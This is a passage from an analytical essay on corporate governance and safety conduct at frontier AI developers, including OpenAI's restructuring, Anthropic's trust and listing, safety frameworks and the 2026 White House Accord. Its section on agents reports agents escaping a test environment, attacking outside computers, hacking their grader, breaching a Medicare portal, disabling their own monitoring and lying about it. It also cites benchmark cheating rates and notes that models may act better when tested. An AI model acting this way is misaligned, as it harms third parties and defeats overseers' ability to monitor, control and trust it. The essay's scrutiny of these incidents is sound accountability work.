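The fourth condition is stronger than anything in Delaware's statute, because it removes the balancing where profit would be most tempting. Its effect depends on who the directors are, and most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on charity law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

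The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" because the non-profit had never imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal was arguably an attempt to do so, but it failed, so it does little to support OpenAI's case.

The attorneys general had interests of their own. OpenAI's first promise in its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) is to keep its headquarters in California, which helps the state's economy but does nothing for safety.

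The foundation received 26% of the company, and the cap on profits was removed. Whether that was a good trade for the public depends on how much money OpenAI makes. Suppose the old caps had limited investors and staff to $1 trillion in total. If the company eventually paid out $800 billion, the foundation would have received nothing under the caps, but would get $208 billion from a 26% stake. If the company paid out $20 trillion, the foundation would have received $19 trillion under the caps, but would get only $5.2 trillion from the stake. The new terms are worse for the foundation once the total exceeds about $1.35 trillion, although it would also receive extra shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. The foundation therefore loses out in the case the founders designed the cap for, where one company builds superintelligence and earns more than any company in history.

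Microsoft ended up with about 27% of OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's computing services.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the foundation and Microsoft. He accused OpenAI's leaders of turning a charity into a moneymaking business. He asked the court to make OpenAI a non-profit again (CGTN, 2026).

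In May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland took less than two hours to decide that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The time limit was three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. Musk said he would appeal.

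No court has therefore decided whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose. The case shows how haphazard private enforcement is. The person who got furthest was a billionaire with a competing AI company, and he lost because he sued too late. The attorneys general are better placed to enforce the 2025 conditions, since they reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI breaks them.

### Anthropic's trust

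Shareholders of a public benefit corporation elect its directors and can replace any who give the public benefit more weight than the shareholders want. Anthropic's founders created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to address this weakness. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's designers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the trustees hold special shares that let them elect a growing number of directors. The trust can now elect four of the company's seven directors.

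A trust can lose its majority on a company's board when a seat goes unfilled. Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan's appointment had given trust-appointed directors a majority of its board. Then Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that his seat was still empty in early October. That left three trust-appointed directors and three others, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break a tie.

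Anthropic rearranged its votes again before it joined the stock market. Its first confidential draft prospectus included no special share for the founders, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), but a later draft added one. The result is:

| Group | Power |
|---|---|
| The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| Seven co-founders | Cast 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other three directors |
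| Ordinary shareholders | Cast the remaining votes on general matters |
| Other employees | Hold separate votes on a few special matters |
| Partners such as Google and Amazon | Hold shares with no general vote |

The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit points out; it would have to appoint directors willing to do so. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule giving the board the final say on whether to release a dangerous model. He called choosing five trustees for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's founders helped pick the first trustees, and trustees now elect their successors.

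The rules for ending Anthropic's trust matter even more than the trust's ordinary powers. Before the company's stock market listing, a supermajority of investors could terminate it, according to Fortune (2026), but the trust agreement was secret, so outsiders had to guess at the details. Ending the trust now requires the agreement of all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

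This protects the trust better against outside investors, since any one founder can save it, but it protects the public less well against the founders. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if trustees wanted to delay a model for more tests, founders and employees could "basically ally" against them. The trust seems weakest when the founders are united, which is when the public would most need someone else to disagree. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. It would gain power once enough founders had left, because their special share would then expire.

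### The pull of capital

By December 2026, four of the five leading American developers were listed on a stock exchange or owned by a company that was. Alphabet and Meta have been listed for many years and give their founders extra votes. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, raised about $75 billion in June. Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised $81 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation*, plus $26 billion in a private sale. OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a listing in June, but Altman said in September that it had delayed the listing. It had raised $122 billion privately in March, mostly from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

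Most of the money goes to computers. Thezvi puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The company cannot cancel most of its cloud contracts, so it owes the money even if it decides that its next model is too dangerous to sell. Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. An investor with no vote can still have considerable influence if it decides when the next payment arrives.

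But money also lets a company delay a product. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, and the two share sales added $107 billion. Together, these would cover about 30% of the commitments even if revenue stopped. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) calls the company unprofitable, but most of its loss of more than $80 billion in the first half of 2026 was an accounting charge caused by its own rising value. It made an operating profit of $1 billion in the second quarter. Amodei said on the day of the listing that the new money "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". He could be right, since a company close to bankruptcy would find delay much harder.

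Staff shareholdings may matter more than outside investors, given what happened at OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of shares, an average of about $44 million each, though the shares are very unevenly distributed. Each co-founder's stake is worth about $20 billion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity. That would leave each with around $4 billion. The pledge reduces the personal temptation, but someone who hopes to give away $16 billion still wants the share price to rise. Employees' special votes depend mostly on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so the employees who could help overrule the trust are largely those who plan to give money away.

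In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for shares in a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's prospectus warned buyers that the company's structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests. The shares nevertheless closed 17% above their offer price on the first day. Investors may think careful AI will sell well, or they may not expect the mission to cost them much.

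### Two readings of the record

On a pessimistic reading, these structures fail when enough money is at stake. Google refused DeepMind's request, OpenAI's employees and investors reversed the board's decision within days, and OpenAI later dropped its cap. Anthropic kept its trust but gave its founders a majority of general votes shortly before selling shares to the public. An expert quoted by Fortune wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI next asked the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement to make a listing easier.

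A more hopeful reading is that these structures led to concessions no ordinary company would have made. OpenAI wanted to end the charity's control but had to keep it. The foundation's 26% stake was worth about $220 billion at the March valuation, and its safety committee can stop a release. Anthropic sold shares to the public but left a majority of board seats in the hands of people with no money in the company. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that Anthropic also planned to put 5% of its shares into a fund for charities or its mission. Stavros Gadinis, who teaches business law at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the founders and the trust had helped Anthropic hold back its Mythos model, though he noted that the company thought it was ahead of its rivals at the time.

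The case that charters and boards can restrain the profit motive is stronger on money than on control. The OpenAI foundation's shares will pay for a great deal of charity. Boards' powers to intervene are harder to judge, because companies publish so little about how boards use them. OpenAI's best safeguards came from public officials who could sue, rather than from the charity's own board. This supports private development under government supervision, but does little to justify letting companies supervise themselves.

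Even a perfect company structure would restrain only the profit motive. Directors who think their rivals are reckless have another reason to hurry, because they want the careful company to win. Armstrong and colleagues include this motive in their race model and call it enmity. Thezvi interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company won't slow down much unless the whole industry does.

There are too few cases to estimate how often such structures fail. Even if DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all count as failures, three independent structures with only a 40% chance of failing each would all fail about 6% of the time. These cases weren't independent, since Musk helped found both OpenAI and xAI. Nobody knows what the same companies would have done with ordinary charters.

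Even so, the one case of November 2023 is enough to show that a legal right to dismiss the chief executive does not guarantee control of a developer. It is still unknown whether a board could win a dispute about safety, because no board has publicly tried to stop a valuable model against the wishes of the company's founders and staff.

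## How developers have acted when safety cost time or money

No board has publicly stopped a valuable model, but executives at Anthropic and OpenAI held back several of their companies' models in 2026. Caution tests a company's priorities when it means losing sales, time or a lead over rivals.

### Models held back

Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June 2026 because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Hindustan Times' *AI wars*, an opinion column, credits the decision with giving responsible organisations time to patch flaws the model had exposed. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months by waiting, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post mostly hostile to the company.

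According to the column, Anthropic was protecting itself from liability. That may be true, since courts could make it pay for a wave of cyberattacks. It also had less to lose by waiting because it believed it was ahead. The public benefited whatever the motive, but a company acting for these reasons might not wait if a rival were equally advanced or if the danger were too large for any court to set damages for.

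In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, it did so because its models had caused a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and because early results suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety rules. The company used the two weeks to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring, and had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September.

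A better example of restraint came later that month, when OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. The model was nearly ready to sell, and no American law required OpenAI to withhold it. But the sacrifice was fairly small, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. OpenAI lost several weeks' sales of a better model and could still sell the old one in the meantime.

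OpenAI was also short of computers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that at a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed a voluntary pause alongside rival developers. Around the same time, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because demand for Astra was using up its capacity. A pause in training costs a developer less when it can use the freed chips to serve paying customers, though Altman's safety concerns may have been entirely sincere.

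### Anthropic's six weeks

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should slow down, because AI was greatly speeding up the development of its own successors and the Hugging Face incident had shown how badly agents could behave. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

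On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its safety work by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic moved staff to security and fixed over 18,000 issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but it means that one of the more careful developers had been training frontier models on systems with these faults.

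WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario that Gan used, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, less than 10% of the six weeks.

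A short delay to one stage of one company's work can clearly cost that company a good deal without slowing the field much. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, its stock of chips keeps growing, and its rivals haven't stopped. The exact number depends on a forecast that could easily be wrong. The delay may be more useful for giving Anthropic time to prepare. If Anthropic makes its servers harder to break into before the next model exists, thieves will have less chance of stealing it.

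Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a developer produced a new frontier model every 90 days and stopped all capability research during the wait, a 14-day wait would stretch the cycle to 104 days, slowing the developer by about 13%. A 60-day wait would slow it by 40%, and a 90-day wait by half. The real effects would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

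Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. But the same post also gives the best evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had told prospective shareholders in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month, and a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

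Investors weren't alarmed by the announcement. Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% that day, although Tech Trenches notes that they were about to join a set of stock indexes, which forces some funds to buy. The company had also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier, so the delay affected a product it couldn't have sold for months anyway. Its decision to pause general releases of newer frontier models until its filters against misuse improve could cost more, depending on how long the pause lasts.

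### Agents that broke out

The Hugging Face incident began when OpenAI was testing unreleased models as agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). A group of agents escaped from the test environment and attacked computers unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack the program that was grading their work, and some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. Nobody was hurt and the damage was slight. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with the same tendencies could hijack computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

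Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives by email that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no new protections, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation carried by DT Next. Outside researchers who found ways to read staff messages and customers' chats said the company also disregarded them at first.

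The emails are the most direct evidence that a developer put a deadline ahead of a safety concern. However, the newspaper's account relies on messages it saw and employees it didn't name. Large companies also receive many warnings about problems that never occur. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company took such concerns seriously and had fixed the flaws that outside researchers reported, but he acknowledged that it needed to improve its security faster.

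In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Either OpenAI took a long time to discover what its agent had done, or it knew and was slow to tell the government. A government that relies on voluntary disclosure needs companies to both detect breaches and report them promptly.

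By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two cases the company disclosed four days later, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. Outside testers OpenAI had invited also found several gaps in its monitoring of agents used inside the company.

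Other developers have had similar failures. Infosecurity Magazine counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents. Ranking the companies by these numbers would be a mistake. If one company's agents break out 20 times and it detects and publishes 18 cases, while another's break out 60 times and it publishes six, the second will appear to have had a third as many incidents when it actually had three times as many. Punishing companies for the number of incidents they disclose would also give them a reason to look less hard for them.

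Running the same tests on every company's models avoids this problem. Gray Swan, a security startup, put AI agents through 25 scenarios in which they could cheat at their tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) gave these results in early December:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
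| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI, the company with the most published incidents, has the model that cheated least. Perhaps the scandal led OpenAI to train out the cheating, and withholding GPT-6.1 Astra may have given it time. The cheating rates of Google's two models differ almost eightfold, so a company's name is a poor guide to how its models behave. The range of rates suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating when they try, so a rate above 50% looks more like a choice than a limit of the technology.

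The tracker tests models that a company has decided to sell, whereas the worst incidents involved models still under development. A model might also recognise a test and behave better during it. Cheating on a task is much less serious than attacking a hospital, so the rates don't directly measure the risk of catastrophe.

### Promises made in 2023 and 2024

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including commitments to test models before release, protect model weights from theft and help people recognise AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored how well each company had kept them, based on evidence the company had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over 50%. Companies scored worst on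 protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may reasonably choose not to disclose its security measures. The study therefore measured openness more than security. OpenAI ranked first in 2025, a year before outsiders found that they could read its employees' messages. But the public can't rely much on a promise that nobody can verify, and the companies could have invited an auditor to confirm their security without publishing the details.

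Developers made a second round of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. Twelve of the 20 signatories eventually published frameworks. xAI produced a draft on time and promised a finished version within three months, but took about six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, several weeks before it published a safety report on the model. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which the company denied.

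In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence, but it did not keep that promise. Fortune reported the following year that the team had repeatedly failed to get the computing power it asked for. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year into a four-year plan. This case is more revealing than a late document because developers compete over computing power, and product teams couldn't use the chips that the safety team was using.

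### Frameworks that change

Most safety frameworks consist of "if-then commitments", a term used by Karnofsky in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). For example, if a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, the company must have certain protections in place before releasing it. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. Few companies had said how much risk they would tolerate or when they would stop development. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

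Karnofsky would probably consider this the wrong test. He argues that companies should publish rough frameworks early and improve them, much as they do with products, because a mature science of AI risk could take decades. He suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they left open. He is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company after writing this. His argument is a good one for 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what a sensible rule would look like. It weakens as models get more dangerous, and it doesn't cover revisions that remove protections.

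Companies have both tightened and loosened their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind expanded its framework in September 2025 to cover the risk that a model might resist attempts to shut it down. OpenAI loosened its own in April 2025, saying that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to stay more careful than the rival. Even so, the clause makes one developer's safeguards depend partly on those of its least careful competitor, as in the race models.

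Anthropic went further in loosening its safety policy. In its original 2023 policy, it promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In May 2025, about a week before a release that would trigger stricter security rules, it narrowed those rules so that they no longer required protection against the most sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, TIME reported, it dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally, reasoning that if one careful company paused, less careful ones would take the lead. It agreed instead to publish regular reports on its models' risks.

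Yet nine months after giving up that promise, Anthropic delayed a training run that its policy did not require it to delay. OpenAI withheld a model a year and a half after giving itself permission to match a reckless rival. Written policies have therefore been a poor guide to conduct in either direction. This is unsurprising, since a company writes its own rules and can change them whenever they become inconvenient.

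The company also decides whether it has reached one of its own thresholds. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought this meant Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much, and the threshold is vague enough that he and Cotra could both be sincere.

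California's law was meant to make such promises firmer. It requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, but the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy the state and keeps its more demanding policy separate. That is understandable, because a company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. A legal minimum that applied regardless of what the company had written would avoid this problem.

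### The White House Accord

The latest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Its six corporate signatories, the five leading American developers and NVIDIA, agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking other systems.
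2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

These are sensible measures, and the first responds to the summer's incidents. However, the accord contains no penalties, and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* confirms that nobody can enforce it in court. President Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose an evaluator it is comfortable with. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the ceremony but didn't sign, although both companies train large models.

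The signatories disagreed about how much they had done. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord states that it may later make sense to turn the measures into law. Gan's model predicts that audits of this kind would make development safer without slowing the race. The final layer of measures relies on boards, which have a weak record of overruling founders.

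METR's work at Anthropic shows what the third layer might look like in practice. Four researchers spent 11 weeks inside the company preparing the November report, and Anthropic has since promised six METR staff the kind of access an employee has. But the company removed the most important evidence from the published version because McCandlish said it could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). As a result, readers can't judge most of the data behind METR's conclusion.

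Independence is also difficult in such a small field. METR takes no money from the developers, and none of its staff held shares in Anthropic at the time. But one of the report's authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and METR says some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR has since tightened its rules, and an author in that position would now have to withdraw. Its findings were unflattering to Anthropic, which suggests that it was not captured. The greater weakness is that METR works there by invitation. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its examiners, Anthropic could end METR's access or refuse to let it publish.

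### Coxon's warning and Amodei's reply

Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. He said the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and told CBS News that superintelligence would be "smart enough to kill us". On this view, a company could keep every promise it has made and still be building something it thinks might cause human extinction.

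IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* reports that Amodei told CNN he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Amodei added that Coxon had described Anthropic as the most responsible developer and was criticising the speed of the whole industry. He objected to stating the danger as a single probability because that makes it sound like a matter of chance, when he thinks it depends on the choices that companies and governments make. When CBS News asked whether Anthropic would stop releasing more advanced models, he said it would not, but that it would test each generation properly.

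Amodei is right that the risk isn't fixed, but people can also estimate the probability of the choices that affect it, including the chance that some developer chooses badly under pressure. Coxon gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable companies, which is good evidence of sincerity, though not of being right about extinction. The two disagree little about the danger. They differ mainly over whether a careful company should keep building, which brings the argument back to competition.

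In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends staying in the race. He says Anthropic's good practices spread because recruits, customers and journalists ask other companies to match them, and he believes the company's "track record validates the overall strategy". There is some evidence for the first claim. OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic did, and the accord then called for some form of outside audit at all six signatories. Thezvi replies that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that neither company has so far given evaluators everything an employee would see.

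A track record is less informative about catastrophes. Five developers operating for four years without one would have a clean record of 20 company-years. If each company had a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of that record would be 82%, and if the annual chance were 5%, it would still be 36%. Someone who initially thought the two annual rates equally likely should now think the lower one about 70% likely. Even at 1% each, the chance that at least one of the five companies causes a catastrophe would be nearly 5% a year. The calculation also overstates the evidence for safety, because it counts years when the companies' models were too weak to cause a catastrophe.

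Smaller failures are more useful evidence. In the 2026 incidents, several developers lost control of agents during routine tests and sometimes didn't notice. The damage was small largely because the agents weren't capable of more. Developers have since improved their monitoring, but whether it is now good enough depends on how quickly the agents are improving. Amodei himself wants every developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own, and thezvi quotes him as writing that nobody should trust large technology companies' self-regulation "as a complete solution".

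## How state and private control of other dangerous technologies have compared

The developers' lapses are a weak argument for state control unless a government would have done better. No government has run a frontier AI laboratory to compare with theirs, but governments and companies have both run reactors, rockets and weapons plants for decades.

### What an owner does where the contract is silent

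*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines when a government should do a job itself and when it should pay a company to do it. It assumes that no contract can specify everything the government wants. A prison contract can specify the calories in a meal, but it can't list every situation in which a guard may use force. The prison's owner decides whatever the contract leaves out. The same applies to regulation, because rules also leave gaps.

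In their model, a manager can put effort into cutting costs, which also lowers quality, or into improving quality. A private owner can cut costs without permission and keeps the whole saving, but must bargain with the government to be paid for better quality and gets half of its value. A government manager needs permission for either change and gets at most half the net benefit, or less if the government could use the idea under a different manager.

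Let c be the money saved by cutting costs, b the damage this does to quality, and β the value of quality improvements. A prime (′) marks the gain or loss from one more dollar's worth of effort, and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how hard the government manager is to replace. Each party keeps working until:

| | Cutting costs | Improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
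| Private owner | c′ = 1 | β′/2 = 1 |
| Government manager | λ(c′ − b′)/2 = 1 | λβ′/2 = 1 |

In the model, a private owner ignores the damage caused by cutting costs and so cuts too much. A government manager takes the damage into account but has little reason to try hard at anything.

Suppose one idea would save $10 million but make the service worth $8 million less, and another would make the service worth $10 million more. Each takes $3 million of effort to develop. A private owner would develop both, because the owner would receive $10 million from the first and $5 million from the second. A government manager with a λ of 0.4 would receive only $0.4 million and $2 million, and so would develop neither. Society would lose $1 million on the first idea and gain $7 million on the second, so it would do better with the private owner. But if the second idea improved the service by only $4 million,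 the private owner would drop it and still develop the first, and society would do better with the state.

State ownership is therefore better when cost-cutting does a lot of damage that no contract can prevent, and either quality improvements matter little or government staff have good reasons to pursue them. Hart and colleagues think prisons probably meet these conditions. At a private prison in Tennessee, 214 staff and prisoners were injured in 15 months, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons, although the prisons may have counted injuries differently. Hart and colleagues prefer private companies for weapons manufacturing, because an army can test whether a missile meets its specification and because invention matters a great deal.

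Frontier AI also depends on invention, which favours companies. But nobody knows how to write a specification for a system that will never deceive its operators, so a developer can save money on safety without breaking any rule. The model also assumes that cutting costs never does more damage than it saves, but skipping $10 million of tests could lead to a catastrophe that costs trillions. Without that assumption, the case for state control is stronger.

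The basic model generously assumes that the government acts in the public interest. When Hart and colleagues relax this assumption, they find that politicians who take bribes privatise too much, while those who hand out jobs to supporters privatise too little. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* disputes the model's explanation for government managers' weak incentives, attributing them to the state's readiness to cover the managers' losses rather than to how easily it can replace the managers.

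### From state monopoly to licensed companies

The United States has tried both state and private control of nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of the country's fissile material and the plants that made it. Companies could take part only as contractors. A 1954 act let them own and run reactors under licence from the commission. The commission had to both promote and regulate the industry until 1974, when Congress separated the two jobs and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

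Companies still feared that a nuclear accident could ruin them. A government study in 1957 estimated that the worst case would kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage. In the same year, the Price-Anderson Act capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, 8% of the estimated property damage. Private insurers covered $60 million and the government promised the rest. The cap helped encourage private investment, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

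Reactor owners have since taken over the government's share. Each one buys $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident cost more than that, all of them would have to contribute to a pool that brings the total to just over $16 billion. Congress would decide who paid for anything beyond that. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the owners of the 95 covered reactors would pay at most about $2.3 billion a year between them, so filling the pool could take nearly seven years. No American accident has exhausted the first layer of insurance, not even the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. But Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than ten times the American pool.

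U.S. law in effect shields nuclear reactor owners from paying damages above $16 billion. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S.* (2016) argues that the cap leaves the public to bear the risk, and that anyone who considers nuclear power safe should be willing to let insurers price it.

The public got licences, inspectors and compulsory insurance in return for capping nuclear plant owners' liability. Each owner would also owe up to about $165 million per reactor for an accident at another owner's plant, so owners have a good reason to care how the others run theirs. After the Three Mile Island accident, they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. A liability cap for AI developers without similar conditions would be a much worse deal for the public.

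The US government owned the technology first, so it could set terms for letting companies in. With AI, companies already own the models and most of the computers, so the government would have to impose conditions on businesses that can operate without its permission.

### Reactors sold to profit-seeking owners

Starting in the late 1990s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had charged regulated prices based on their costs, but the new owners sold power at market prices, and critics expected them to cut corners on safety.

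Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing how safety changed at the reactors that were sold with how it changed at those that weren't, a method called difference-in-differences. If safety was improving everywhere, the unsold reactors would show it, and only the extra change would count as an effect of the sale. The study also took account of differences in the reactors' size and technology. It used several measures of safety:

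- unplanned changes in power that signal a malfunction, known as initiating events;
- fires;
- serious enforcement actions by the regulator;
- workers' exposure to radiation.

All of these fell at the reactors that were sold, relative to the others. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but the improvement is still striking because the sold reactors were also running more. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) found that the sales and the mergers that followed were associated with a 10% rise in operating efficiency, mostly because reactors shut down less often and for less time.

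The safety gains may not be real. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of research on initiating events, and found a much smaller effect. It was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. But a finding of no clear improvement still counts against the critics' prediction that safety would get worse.

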